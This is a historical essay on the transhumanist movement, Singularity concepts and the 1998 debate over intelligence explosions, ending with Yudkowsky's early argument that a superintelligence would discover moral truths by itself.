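# Benevolent AI as a goal in transhumanist and Singularity thought

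## The transhumanist movement and its main groups

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, such as ageing and limited intelligence. It became a movement in California in the late 1980s. From about 1990, its members used mailing lists and small organisations to discuss machines more intelligent than any human, when the subject had no academic field. One faction came to believe that nothing mattered more than making such a machine benevolent, meaning that it would act for the good of humans or of all sentient beings. Other transhumanists thought the goal premature or impossible, and many had other interests.

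The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "Transhumanism" as the title of a 1957 essay, before the movement existed. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that Huxley left technology out and wrote of "techniques of spiritual development". The modern sense comes from the British-born philosopher Max More, who in 1990 defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that advocate using science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form. Transhumanists call the result a posthuman, a being descended from humans or made by them, whose abilities far exceed those of anyone now alive.

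### What transhumanists hoped for

The oldest transhumanist hope is for longer life. Transhumanists pursue it through ageing research and cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in case later medicine can repair and revive them. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched the idea of cryonics in the 1960s. Few people signed up, but Farman treats the cryonics scene as where the movement's core of biologists, space enthusiasts and computer scientists first gathered.

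Enhancement means raising the abilities of people who are already healthy. Enhancing intelligence with drugs, genetic changes, implants or computer links is usually called intelligence amplification.

Uploading would copy the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. A machine would scan the brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and add a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. Transhumanists disagree about whether the person would survive uploading.

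Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build objects molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. Such machines could make almost anything cheaply, including weapons. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that they were impossible.

Transhumanists also hoped for artificial intelligence, by which they meant a machine that can reason about anything a person can. The next step was superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In their view, such an intellect would cause a break in history, which they called the Singularity.

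These hopes depend on one another. Nanotechnology might repair frozen bodies or scan brains for uploading, and a superintelligence might invent whatever was still missing. People who share all these hopes could therefore still disagree about which should come first.

Farman puts the mind at the core of transhumanism. On his account, transhumanists believe that mind reduces to information, that machines can therefore be conscious, and that machines will eventually make humans of flesh obsolete. He also reports a division between "carbon-based" transhumanists, who want better bodies, and "silicon-based" ones, who look to computers. His description of the core beliefs fits the silicon-based camp much better than the carbon-based one. The Extropians, the best-documented early group, accommodated both.

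### The groups, from 1986 to 2000

Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book on molecular nanotechnology, in 1986. That year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use. Foresight did not call itself transhumanist, but it shared people with the groups that did. For example, Robin Hanson, now an economist, worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA in the 1980s. After moving to California in 1984, he met Drexler and saw a draft of the book. Drexler was keynote speaker at the Extropians' third conference, in San Jose in August 1997, according to Extropy Institute's *New address/phone, info update*.

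More founded the Extropians. According to a 1995 profile in The Observer, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor while he was a student at Oxford in the mid-1980s. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate and met Tom Bell, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow. Their magazine *Extropy*, whose name Bell coined to mean the opposite of entropy, first appeared in the late summer of 1988. Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed* gives the first print run as fifty copies. Goertzel, an AI researcher, took part in the movement's mailing lists and later became one of the main critics of the plans for a benevolent AI. Although *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things, the term is more a slogan than a measurable quantity.

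The Extropy Institute, a mailing list and a series of conferences followed. The group had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is the free-market idea that good arrangements grow out of voluntary dealings without anyone planning them, and it gave the early group its libertarian flavour. Max More later replaced it with "open society". The institute lasted until 2006, when its president, Natasha Vita-More, announced in *Next Steps* that the board considered its mission essentially complete.

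Two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation open to transhumanists of all political views and a version of the movement that universities could take seriously. The association issued a short declaration of principles and a long *Transhumanist FAQ*, which more than fifty people commented on. Bostrom (2003) wrote the widely used version 2.1. From 2001 the sociologist James Hughes turned the association from a loose network into an incorporated body with a constitution and local chapters. Hughes is a technoprogressive, a transhumanist of the democratic left who wants enhancement regulated for safety and shared widely, and under him the association's politics differed noticeably from the Extropians'. It claimed about 3,000 members by 2005 and later took the name Humanity+.

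Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was the last of the founders and by far the youngest. He had no formal education after high school age and had been writing to the Extropians list since his teens. In April 1999 a notice to that list, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), announced a separate forum for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as well as wait for it. Newcomers had to apply. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians who had founded their institute and Drexler's, where the first money came from, and what the charters said. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he added. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000 he discussed the idea of an institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and in July the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded. The same year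 he launched the SL4 list, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil founded none of these groups, but he introduced the Singularity to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Many outsiders know only his version of the idea.

### A movement that met by e-mail

For years, most of these people argued on the Extropians mailing list. A subscriber wrote to one address, and a program forwarded the message to every other subscriber. The software also changed the headers so that ordinary replies went to everyone, and replying privately took extra effort. A shared subject line kept each discussion together. A student in Sweden could argue with an established author without either of them needing an editor's permission.

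More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, recalled that Perry Metzger started the list in 1991 and soon handed it over. At first only members of the institute and other paying subscribers could read it, and most of them knew one another in person. Greg Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, wrote that the fee had ended a little over three years earlier, after which many strangers joined. Traffic was heavy even before that, and for most of 1993 it exceeded that of the Cypherpunks, a busy cryptography list. The Extropians tried rating posts and setting quotas for posters, without success.

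David McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, reproduced the full welcome file in which the list's organisers set out eleven areas of interest. Life extension comes first, the augmentation of human intelligence second, and "Artificial intelligence and artificial life" fifth, ahead of nanotechnology. The file contains nothing about making an AI safe or kind. The recommended books include *Engines of Creation*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and David Friedman's case for a society without government.

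Newcomers also learned not to use the list for "debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. This rule probably helped discussions of AI go as far as they did, since nobody had to argue repeatedly that thinking machines were possible. It also drove away the people most likely to find fault with the premises.

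The organisers had set up a "private legal code" for disputes, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. It was a small experiment in the kind of law many subscribers favoured for society at large. *Re: This List--Public, Private, or Other?* (1994) contains a complaint from a contributor to the Cypherpunks list that the Extropians treated their list as private property and expelled people at will. He argued that disgusted members then left and the property lost its value. By 2001 the managers had relaxed. *List Rules Part 1* describes a hands-off policy that relied on "a spontaneous order of sorts". The extreme exception was a moratorium on arguments about guns in 1999.

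At its best, the list worked like a seminar. In 1998 Hanson invited comments on a paper by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularized the Singularity. Thirteen people responded, Vinge answered them, and in September the discussion moved to the list. A selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes two from Vinge and two from Yudkowsky, who was then about nineteen. Yudkowsky thought that More, in his comment, had underestimated how different an AI would be from humans, and the disagreement led Yudkowsky to start work on his first long design for an AI.

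The same people often moved from one list to the next. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the programmer Wei Dai posted to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and, starting in 2009, to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging.

### What survives, and who tells the story

Most of the first five years of the Extropians list is lost. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that no archive of those years existed. The list had been private, partly so that people could speak without their employers finding out. When Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, learned of the loss, he compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Historians of 1991 to 1996 have the magazine, the books, and any messages that people forwarded elsewhere.

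Public archiving began in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server, and the record runs into the early 2000s. *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) announced a searchable copy with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors. The site has since added the successor list, extropy-chat, bringing the total to 256,000 messages. According to a veteran of both lists, there is a gap of about a year and a half between the end of the older public copy and the start of the successor's archive.

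Much of the written history comes from participants. Bostrom wrote an account of transhumanist thought in 2005, and Luke Muehlhauser wrote one of the growing concern about AI in 2012, while he was running the Singularity Institute. Both knew their material, but Bostrom's account included the association he had founded, which he presented as a more mature successor to a scene that some critics had found cultish. Muehlhauser apologised for giving his colleague Yudkowsky more room than Hanson or Bostrom, but some readers still objected to the reverent tone.

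Selection is a bigger problem than tone. Muehlhauser was tracing the history of one idea, so he wrote mostly about that idea, and a reader could easily mistake it for the list's main topic. Anyone who reads the archive with today's debates in mind is prone to a similar mistake. *A double feature on the extropians* expresses surprise at how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential) was already there in 1996. The argument was there, but a striking thread doesn't show how many of the 2,000 authors cared about it.

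Accounts of the movement disagree or err on basic facts. The Extropy Institute's closing letter dates its founding to 1990, Muehlhauser to 1991 and Bostrom to 1992. Muehlhauser also believed that all mailing-list posts from before 1998 were private, although the welcome file of October 1996 told subscribers that their posts would go into a public archive. Farman, an outsider to the movement, writes that the World Transhumanist Association emerged in 1998 from the dissolution of the Extropy Institute, but the institute closed in 2006. One of the institute's two founders overstates the Extropian community's role in a comment carried by the newsletter of Roots of Progress, crediting people in it with having "developed AI and neural nets", a technology decades older than the community.

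### Three pictures of the future

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, the historian Apolline Taillandier (2021) sorts the movement by its ideas instead of its organisations. She studied mainly American writings since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, and found three pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. Each includes a different account of what drives history, drawn from postwar liberalism.

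Her lists pair off in order. The Promethean picture goes with cryonics writers such as Ettinger. In it, individuals with unlimited freedom drive history by remaking themselves through technology. The spontaneous picture goes with nanotechnology and the circle around Drexler. In this picture, the market drives history by using knowledge that no single planner could collect, an idea that clearly resembles the Extropians' fifth principle. The scalar picture goes with the writers on superintelligence, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A scalar is a quantity that can be added up, and in this picture the future depends on rationally summing individual interests over the very long term.

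These differences affect how people think about benevolent AI. Someone who sums everybody's interests over the long term has a strong reason to care what goals the first superintelligence will have, while a believer in spontaneous order has a reason to distrust anyone who proposes to decide this in advance for everybody else. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, another of Taillandier's essays, divides the movement's visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative. These range from utopias of revolutionary change to warnings of catastrophe and plans to preserve civilisation.

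Her types describe texts better than they describe people. Max More, for example, fits more than one type. He had signed up to be frozen, included spontaneous order among his principles, and led the Extropy Institute, on whose mailing list Yudkowsky found his first audience.

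## What transhumanists meant by the Singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity. Physicists use the word for places where general relativity breaks down, such as the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to human history. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, cite a recollection published in 1958 by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. The two men had talked about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

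By 1996 transhumanists were using the word "Singularity" in incompatible ways. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the Extropians list, wrote in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that some subscribers meant a literally infinite rate of progress. Others meant a point in history after which things would be so different that people living before it could not comprehend them. An old Extropian FAQ defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down.

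### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the confused uses of "Singularity" into three schools of thought, and his division is still the most useful. For each school, he identified a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He called the first school Accelerating Change, and its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil. The core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps to make more technology, so people are wrong to expect only roughly as much change in the future as they have already lived through. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He also thought the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. By his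 figures, computing power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end. He later put the Singularity at about 2045.

The Event Horizon school, based on an idea of Vernor Vinge's, is named after the boundary around a black hole, which no information from inside can cross. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The school's core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The argument is that you must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so you must be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do.

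The third school, the Intelligence Explosion, goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

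Yudkowsky based his strong version of Good's idea on the nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average. He claimed that each improvement in intelligence would likewise trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

The core claims support one another, but each could be true alone. Technology could keep accelerating for centuries under human management without any machine redesigning itself. An intelligence explosion could happen even after hardware had stopped improving, if somebody found the right program. Yudkowsky held this view in 1998, writing in one of the fifteen selected posts by Finney and colleagues that the world's existing computers would be enough for a Singularity even if no field except his own made any progress.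 Minds that we cannot understand could also arise slowly, over several generations, without an intelligence explosion.

The strong claims of the three schools contradict one another. Someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099 is predicting events beyond Vinge's horizon and assuming that superhuman engineers will improve computers no faster than human ones did. Yudkowsky complained that popular accounts mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". He credited Vinge with the original meaning and counted himself, with Good, among the advocates of the intelligence explosion.

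### The arithmetic of infinity

Yudkowsky had once relied heavily on the computing trend himself. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he wrote to a man whom Fortune magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) introduced the Singularity in six numbered lines. He wrote that computers double in power every eighteen months, then restated this as every eighteen *subjective* months, meaning months as the researchers experience them. On his account, computing power goes to infinity three years after computers match human researchers.

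Suppose that computers as capable as human researchers take over the work of designing computers. They need eighteen months to double the speed of the hardware. They then run on the new hardware and think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months' worth of thinking takes nine months by the calendar. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

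An infinite number of doublings fits into three years. The date in the letter also depends on Yudkowsky's figures for the human brain, 10^17 operations per second, and for the computers of 1996, 10^12. Closing that gap of a factor of 100,000 takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at eighteen months each. Adding the final three years gives the end of 2024, and Yudkowsky wrote "approximately 2025".

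He did not believe the calculation himself. In the same letter he called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria also doubles at a steady rate but does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. Three years later he was still proud enough of the idea to ask the list, in *Whose fault are the infinities?*, whether he had been the first to suggest the infinity. He credited Good and Vinge with the feedback.

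A single equation covers his case and the alternatives. Let C be computing power and let its rate of growth depend on how much of it already exists:

dC/dt = kC^p

The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent p measures how strongly existing computing power speeds up the creation of more. If p is 1, the solution is C = C₀e^(kt), ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long and C is finite on every date. If p is greater than 1, the solution is

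C = [C₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

The expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = C₀^(1−p) ÷ ((p−1)k), when C becomes infinite. If p is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Yudkowsky's assumption amounts to p = 2. With machine researchers, the percentage growth rate of computing power is proportional to their speed, which is C, so the absolute growth rate is proportional to C². The table shows how much the choice of p affects growth when the first doubling always takes eighteen months.

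| Value of p | First three doublings, in months | Time until C is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18, 9, 4.5 | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 18, 12.7, 9 | about 5 years |
| 1.1 | 18, 16.8, 15.7 | about 22 years |
| 1 | 18, 18, 18 | never |
| 0.5 | 18, 25.5, 36 | never |

Feedback alone is therefore not enough for a singularity. In his 1996 reply, Finney pointed out that engineers already used the latest computers to design the next ones, and that such a loop produces exponential growth. Kurzweil's curve climbs faster than exponential growth (the p = 1 case) because its growth rate also rises exponentially, but it still has a finite value on every date. His Singularity is a period of extremely fast but finite change.

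The historical record doesn't settle whether growth leads to a mathematical singularity either. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* considers the times when growth has jumped to a faster rate. If every jump multiplies the rate by the same factor, the series leads to a mathematical singularity, but a series in which the factor shrinks with each jump can fit the same history without leading to one.

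### What the arithmetic leaves out

Eleven days before the letter, Robin Hanson raised two objections to an earlier version that Yudkowsky had posted, which used two-year doublings. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson replied that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a constant doubling time in subjective years. The second objection is more damaging, because the steps shrink by half only if each doubling requires exactly as much thought as the last. If each required twice as much thought as the last, the faster researchers would take the same amount of time for every doubling, and p would fall to 1.

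Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, denied the premise that computer power was still doubling. He thought machines were already near saturation, because they were hardly getting faster at moving data in and out of memory.

The calculation also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose instead that three of the first eighteen months go into building and testing a new chip, and that faster thought cannot shorten this work. The doublings then take 18, 10.5, 6.75 and about 4.9 months, approaching three months but never falling below it. Computing power never becomes infinite, but it ends up growing about sixteen-fold every year, which most people would still consider a break in history.

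### The debate of 1998

Hanson set up the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea because he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998) reported that he had invited 34 people to write comments of up to 1,500 words. The thirteen who did included Max More, Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) lists everyone he invited, including I. J. Good, Drexler, Moravec and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, none of whom commented. The open debate on the Extropians mailing list ran from 6 to 20 September.

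In his answers to the commentators, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that once it existed, it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said repeatedly that nothing had to become infinite. He had chosen the word "singularity" for its sense in physics, as a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it.

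#### Why growth might stay ordinary

Hanson attacked the assumption that smarter beings would produce still smarter ones ever faster. He wrote that people imagine an engineer making himself 1 per cent smarter and assume the task is equally hard each time. In practice, people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the gains from further schooling decline. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but design problems had also become harder, and chips kept improving at the old pace. Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in speed or intelligence makes some production cheaper, so total output jumps, but the growth rate afterwards need not change.

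When the open discussion began, Hanson (1998) made timing the central issue in *Singularity*. He said most thoughtful people would grant that almost anything might happen in a billion years, and asked why Vinge expected comparable changes within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

Vinge's case was an analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the real world, which is slow. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they adapt thousands of times faster. He argued in his essay that machines running such simulations at still higher speeds would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of the lower animals.

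Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors, biological or electronic, get faster. He objected that human progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster. Computers had also become vastly faster in the twentieth century, yet the growth rate of the world economy had barely changed. Finney replied that computers might have to pass a threshold first, since they still supplied a tiny share of the world's thinking power. Hanson answered that once they supplied most of it, the present trend would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

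In another of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson then turned to Yudkowsky's doubling argument, which he called the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that he had seen. On one reading, the speed of improvement depends on all the thinking that humanity does, so computer hardware should have improved faster as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. On the other, it depends on the thinking that goes into hardware research, so the doubling time should have shortened as more people entered the field. Hanson believed that it had not, but this was an impression, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

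Yudkowsky readily gave up the calculation, writing that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He kept the conclusion, arguing that once machines influenced the speed of research, the human record would no longer be a reliable guide, and that gains in the quality of thought would matter more than speed. This reply has some merit, because all of Hanson's evidence came from a world in which every researcher was human, but it left Yudkowsky with no numbers to support his conclusion. On a later web page he wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", and he declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

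#### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More expected human-level AI but doubted nearly everything that was supposed to come after it. Vinge himself had said that a dog that thinks very fast still cannot play chess. More applied the same reasoning to human-level minds, arguing that speeding one up only produces human-level thoughts more quickly. Human scientists had not yet worked out how to make themselves smarter, and a human-level AI might do no better unless it had fundamentally better ideas. He thought the step to superintelligence could take years, decades or even centuries.

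In More's view, even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, and its experiments would take time. Firms had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in their productivity. More summed up his forecast as "a Surge, not a Singularity". Benford made a similar point in terms of physics, writing that a "resistive term" in the equation, meaning anything that works imperfectly or pushes back, keeps a quantity from going to infinity.

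Vinge agreed with Benford about infinity but thought that superhuman beings would soon build their own infrastructure and stop depending on the people they had left behind. If he was right, this also answers More, though More would have disputed it. Vinge's only argument about the speed of the transition was his analogy with evolution. He admitted that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and said he hoped for one.

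He also suggested an argument for the sceptics. The usefulness of software may grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same small amount. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and pointed to the regular collapse of large software projects as a possible symptom. In September 1998 he ranked the possible futures and put a very hard takeoff first. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks. His second was a future in which people never learn to manage complex software, so there is no Singularity. He ranked intelligence amplification lower.

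#### Whether anyone could understand posthumans

Vinge said that most people he met doubted that machines could ever match humans. The commentators of 1998 were more ready to accept that machines could, and they objected mainly to his statement that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable. Vinge had compared humans facing a superhuman mind to goldfish facing humans.

Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly about anything. Humans can, and he argued that a creature with general language and a good theory of minds can grasp a great deal about minds more capable than its own. Finney thought that the analogy failed even for insects. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals, and that simple rule covers all it needs to predict about people. Humans might likewise predict some posthuman behaviour without following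 posthuman thought. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that prediction does not require certainty, only judging some futures more likely than others. Physics also rules some futures out, probably including any with faster-than-light signals.

The chess example has the same flaw, because a spectator who cannot predict a given move by Deep Blue can still be confident that it will beat him.

Vinge still felt that the strong claim was right, but he had no decisive argument for it and found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but receive extraordinarily good intuitions from an immense unconscious part. Vinge (2011) later described the Singularity more plainly to an audience of librarians, saying that technology could fairly soon let us create or become creatures that surpass humans in every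 intellectual and creative dimension.

For anyone who hoped for a benevolent AI, the most important question in this debate was whether anything could be known about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom wrote that if nothing can be known about it, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well, since nobody can tell what any present action would lead to. He thought that the values of whoever built the first superintelligence would largely determine what came afterwards. Planning for a good outcome in this way is possible if the Singularity is an intelligence explosion, but not if it is a true event horizon.

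Hanson considered the exercise a partial failure. He had hoped that Vinge would defend his claims about timing, or that everyone would agree Vinge had not supported them. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy, and that a supporter's analysis should count too. By 16 September Hanson had given up. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed at much greater length in 2008.

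### Szabo's scepticism

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for inventing the idea of smart contracts, received Hanson's invitation in 1998 but did not comment. He set out his disagreement on his blog in 2011. By then, the Singularity movement had its own institute and university, and friends of his had become involved in it. He accepted that computers help to improve computers and that growth might be faster than exponential for a time, but he called the Singularity itself incoherent and "basically a religious idea".

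His first argument came from physics. Computing needs matter, and a civilisation can gather matter only from the region it has had time to reach. Even if it expands at the speed of light, the volume of that region grows with the cube of time, far more slowly than any exponential. Exponential growth in computing must therefore level off into an S-curve. The argument is sound, but it rules out only a literal infinity, which Vinge had never claimed. As one of Szabo's readers objected, computing could double many more times before it came near the physical limits.

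Szabo's economic argument was more original. He argued that machines had taken over human mental work one piece at a time, beginning with arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting, and that each piece had its own burst of fast growth. General intelligence had never grown this way, and he doubted that it existed even in humans. He predicted that specialised machines would outcompete any general machine someone did build. That prediction has held up poorly, because general-purpose language models now write software, translate, and solve mathematical problems, and have displaced many of the specialised programs that once did those jobs.

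A third argument has held up better. Szabo had worked with evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a design by random variation and selection. He reported that they did well where a computer could test each candidate accurately in simulation, as with electrical circuits, and badly almost everywhere else. He expected fast progress in fields that are easy to simulate and slow progress in the rest. In the equation, p would vary by field and be lowest where people have to wait for real-world results.

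### Evidence on the exponent

Nobody in 1998 could measure p for machine researchers, because there were none. The infinity that Yudkowsky's letter dated to 2025 did not occur. In 2025 and 2026, however, developers used AI systems for a growing part of the programming and experimentation behind the next generation of systems. The loop he described now partly exists, though people still choose the problems and judge the results.

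The existence of the loop reveals little about the value of p. Most of the evidence concerns how much of the work AI does, such as the share of code it writes or the length of the tasks it can finish alone. Those figures could rise in the same way whether p were 0.5 or 2. Estimating p would require knowing how fast AI improves at several levels of AI assistance while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. In practice, companies have spent far more on both, so a shortening doubling time might reflect feedback from AI or just larger budgets.

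The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and test scores, unlike operations per second, have no natural scale. Even a reliable estimate for today's mixture of people and machines might not hold once people were no longer involved, as Yudkowsky argued in his 1998 reply to Hanson. In a later paper that starts from Good's essay, Yudkowsky called the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence an open problem. The evidence so far is compatible with p above or below 1.

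## The belief that a superior intelligence would be good by itself

Bostrom had stressed in the 1998 debate how much would depend on who built the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who was keener than almost anyone to build one, did not see this as a problem because he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what was right and do it, whatever its makers wanted. It is hard to tell how many of his allies agreed, because most of the surviving arguments are his own. But he ran their mailing list and wrote their statement of principles.

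### From believers to activists

The Extropian Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the Singularity. Nobody had to do anything to qualify.

In April 1999, Yudkowsky applied the word "Singularitarian" to activists. In the charter of his new mailing list, posted as *LIST: Singularitarians*, he described its members as people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors, and he admitted that he would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Members could propose a company, ask for web space or find out where to get a brain scan. They could not discuss "philosophy, ethics, and morality", or whether a future was desirable in principle. They could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific plan, but any other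 such discussion belonged on the Extropians list.

He had a practical reason for the ban, since people had complained that the Extropians talked too much and did too little. But a group that thought the fate of the world depended on the values it gave a machine could hardly have ruled ethics off topic.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, set out what the word should mean. He had tried to write principles that would work as strict tests, even for an AI, and found that most needed so many qualifications that they became dull. He kept four as the definition:

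- **Singularity.** A Singularitarian wants technology to create greater-than-human intelligence. People could disagree about what would follow.
- **Activism.** Belief is not enough. Yudkowsky scored occasional help at 25 per cent, looking for chances to help at 50, and full-scale planning at 80.
- **Ultratechnology.** The Singularity is a natural event that people cause by technical means. Members with religious motives were welcome if they kept them out of the engineering.
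- **Globalism.** A Singularitarian must be willing to share the fate of everybody else. Someone who wants to be the first uploaded mind and leave humanity behind does not qualify.

None of the four defining principles required anyone to make the machine benevolent. Globalism came closest to a rule about outcomes, but it did not require altruism. A member could expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, provided that he expected to die too. Five further principles described typical members, including their independence from leaders and opposition to banning technologies.

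### The argument from intelligence to goodness

Yudkowsky's confidence rested on three premises:

1. There are moral truths, or goals that are objectively best.
2. A greater intelligence will find them.
3. Whoever finds them will act on them.

If all three are true, the builder's values hardly matter, because a machine that starts with bad goals, or none, will correct itself as it becomes more intelligent.

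The fullest version of this argument is in a long web document, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky 1999). Yudkowsky opened by giving humanity the same role as every other technological species, "to become or create our successors". He later asked whether an AI that began with no goals could reason its way to any. He answered "Yes", a reply quoted in *Real meaning of life has been found*, a forum post by a reader who still accepts the argument.

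The reasoning starts with a machine that does not know whether anything is worth doing. If nothing is, its choice makes no difference. If something is, a greater intelligence has a better chance of finding out what it is and achieving it. The machine should therefore aim at greater intelligence in the meantime. Let p be the probability that something is objectively worth doing, and V(a) the value of action a if so. The expected value of the action is

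p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0

Because the second term is always zero, the same action is best whether p is 0.99 or one in a million. A machine that is almost certain that life is meaningless therefore still has a reason to act.

Yudkowsky called a design based on this idea an Interim Goal System, because the machine would use its initial goals only until it found the real ones. In March 1999 he told the Extropians, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that the design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one option in each choice was "most correct", and sceptics of objective morality could qualify that phrase by adding "to the AI".

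The argument's weak point is the machine's motive. A commenter on the forum post asked why a machine with no goals would carry out the calculation at all. If it did, and learned that some other goal was better, it would still need a reason to adopt that goal. The argument rests on the unstated assumption that the supposedly blank machine wants to do whatever is most correct, which is what a sceptic doubts.

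In *Re: The Adventures of an Existentialist* (October 1999), Yudkowsky made fun of his own position by parodying an old text adventure game. The player is an "Externalist Singularitarian" who has eight million dollars and a chicken sandwich but doesn't know how to code an AI. When the player asks for the score, the game replies that he isn't intelligent enough to know it.

### Whether there are moral truths to find

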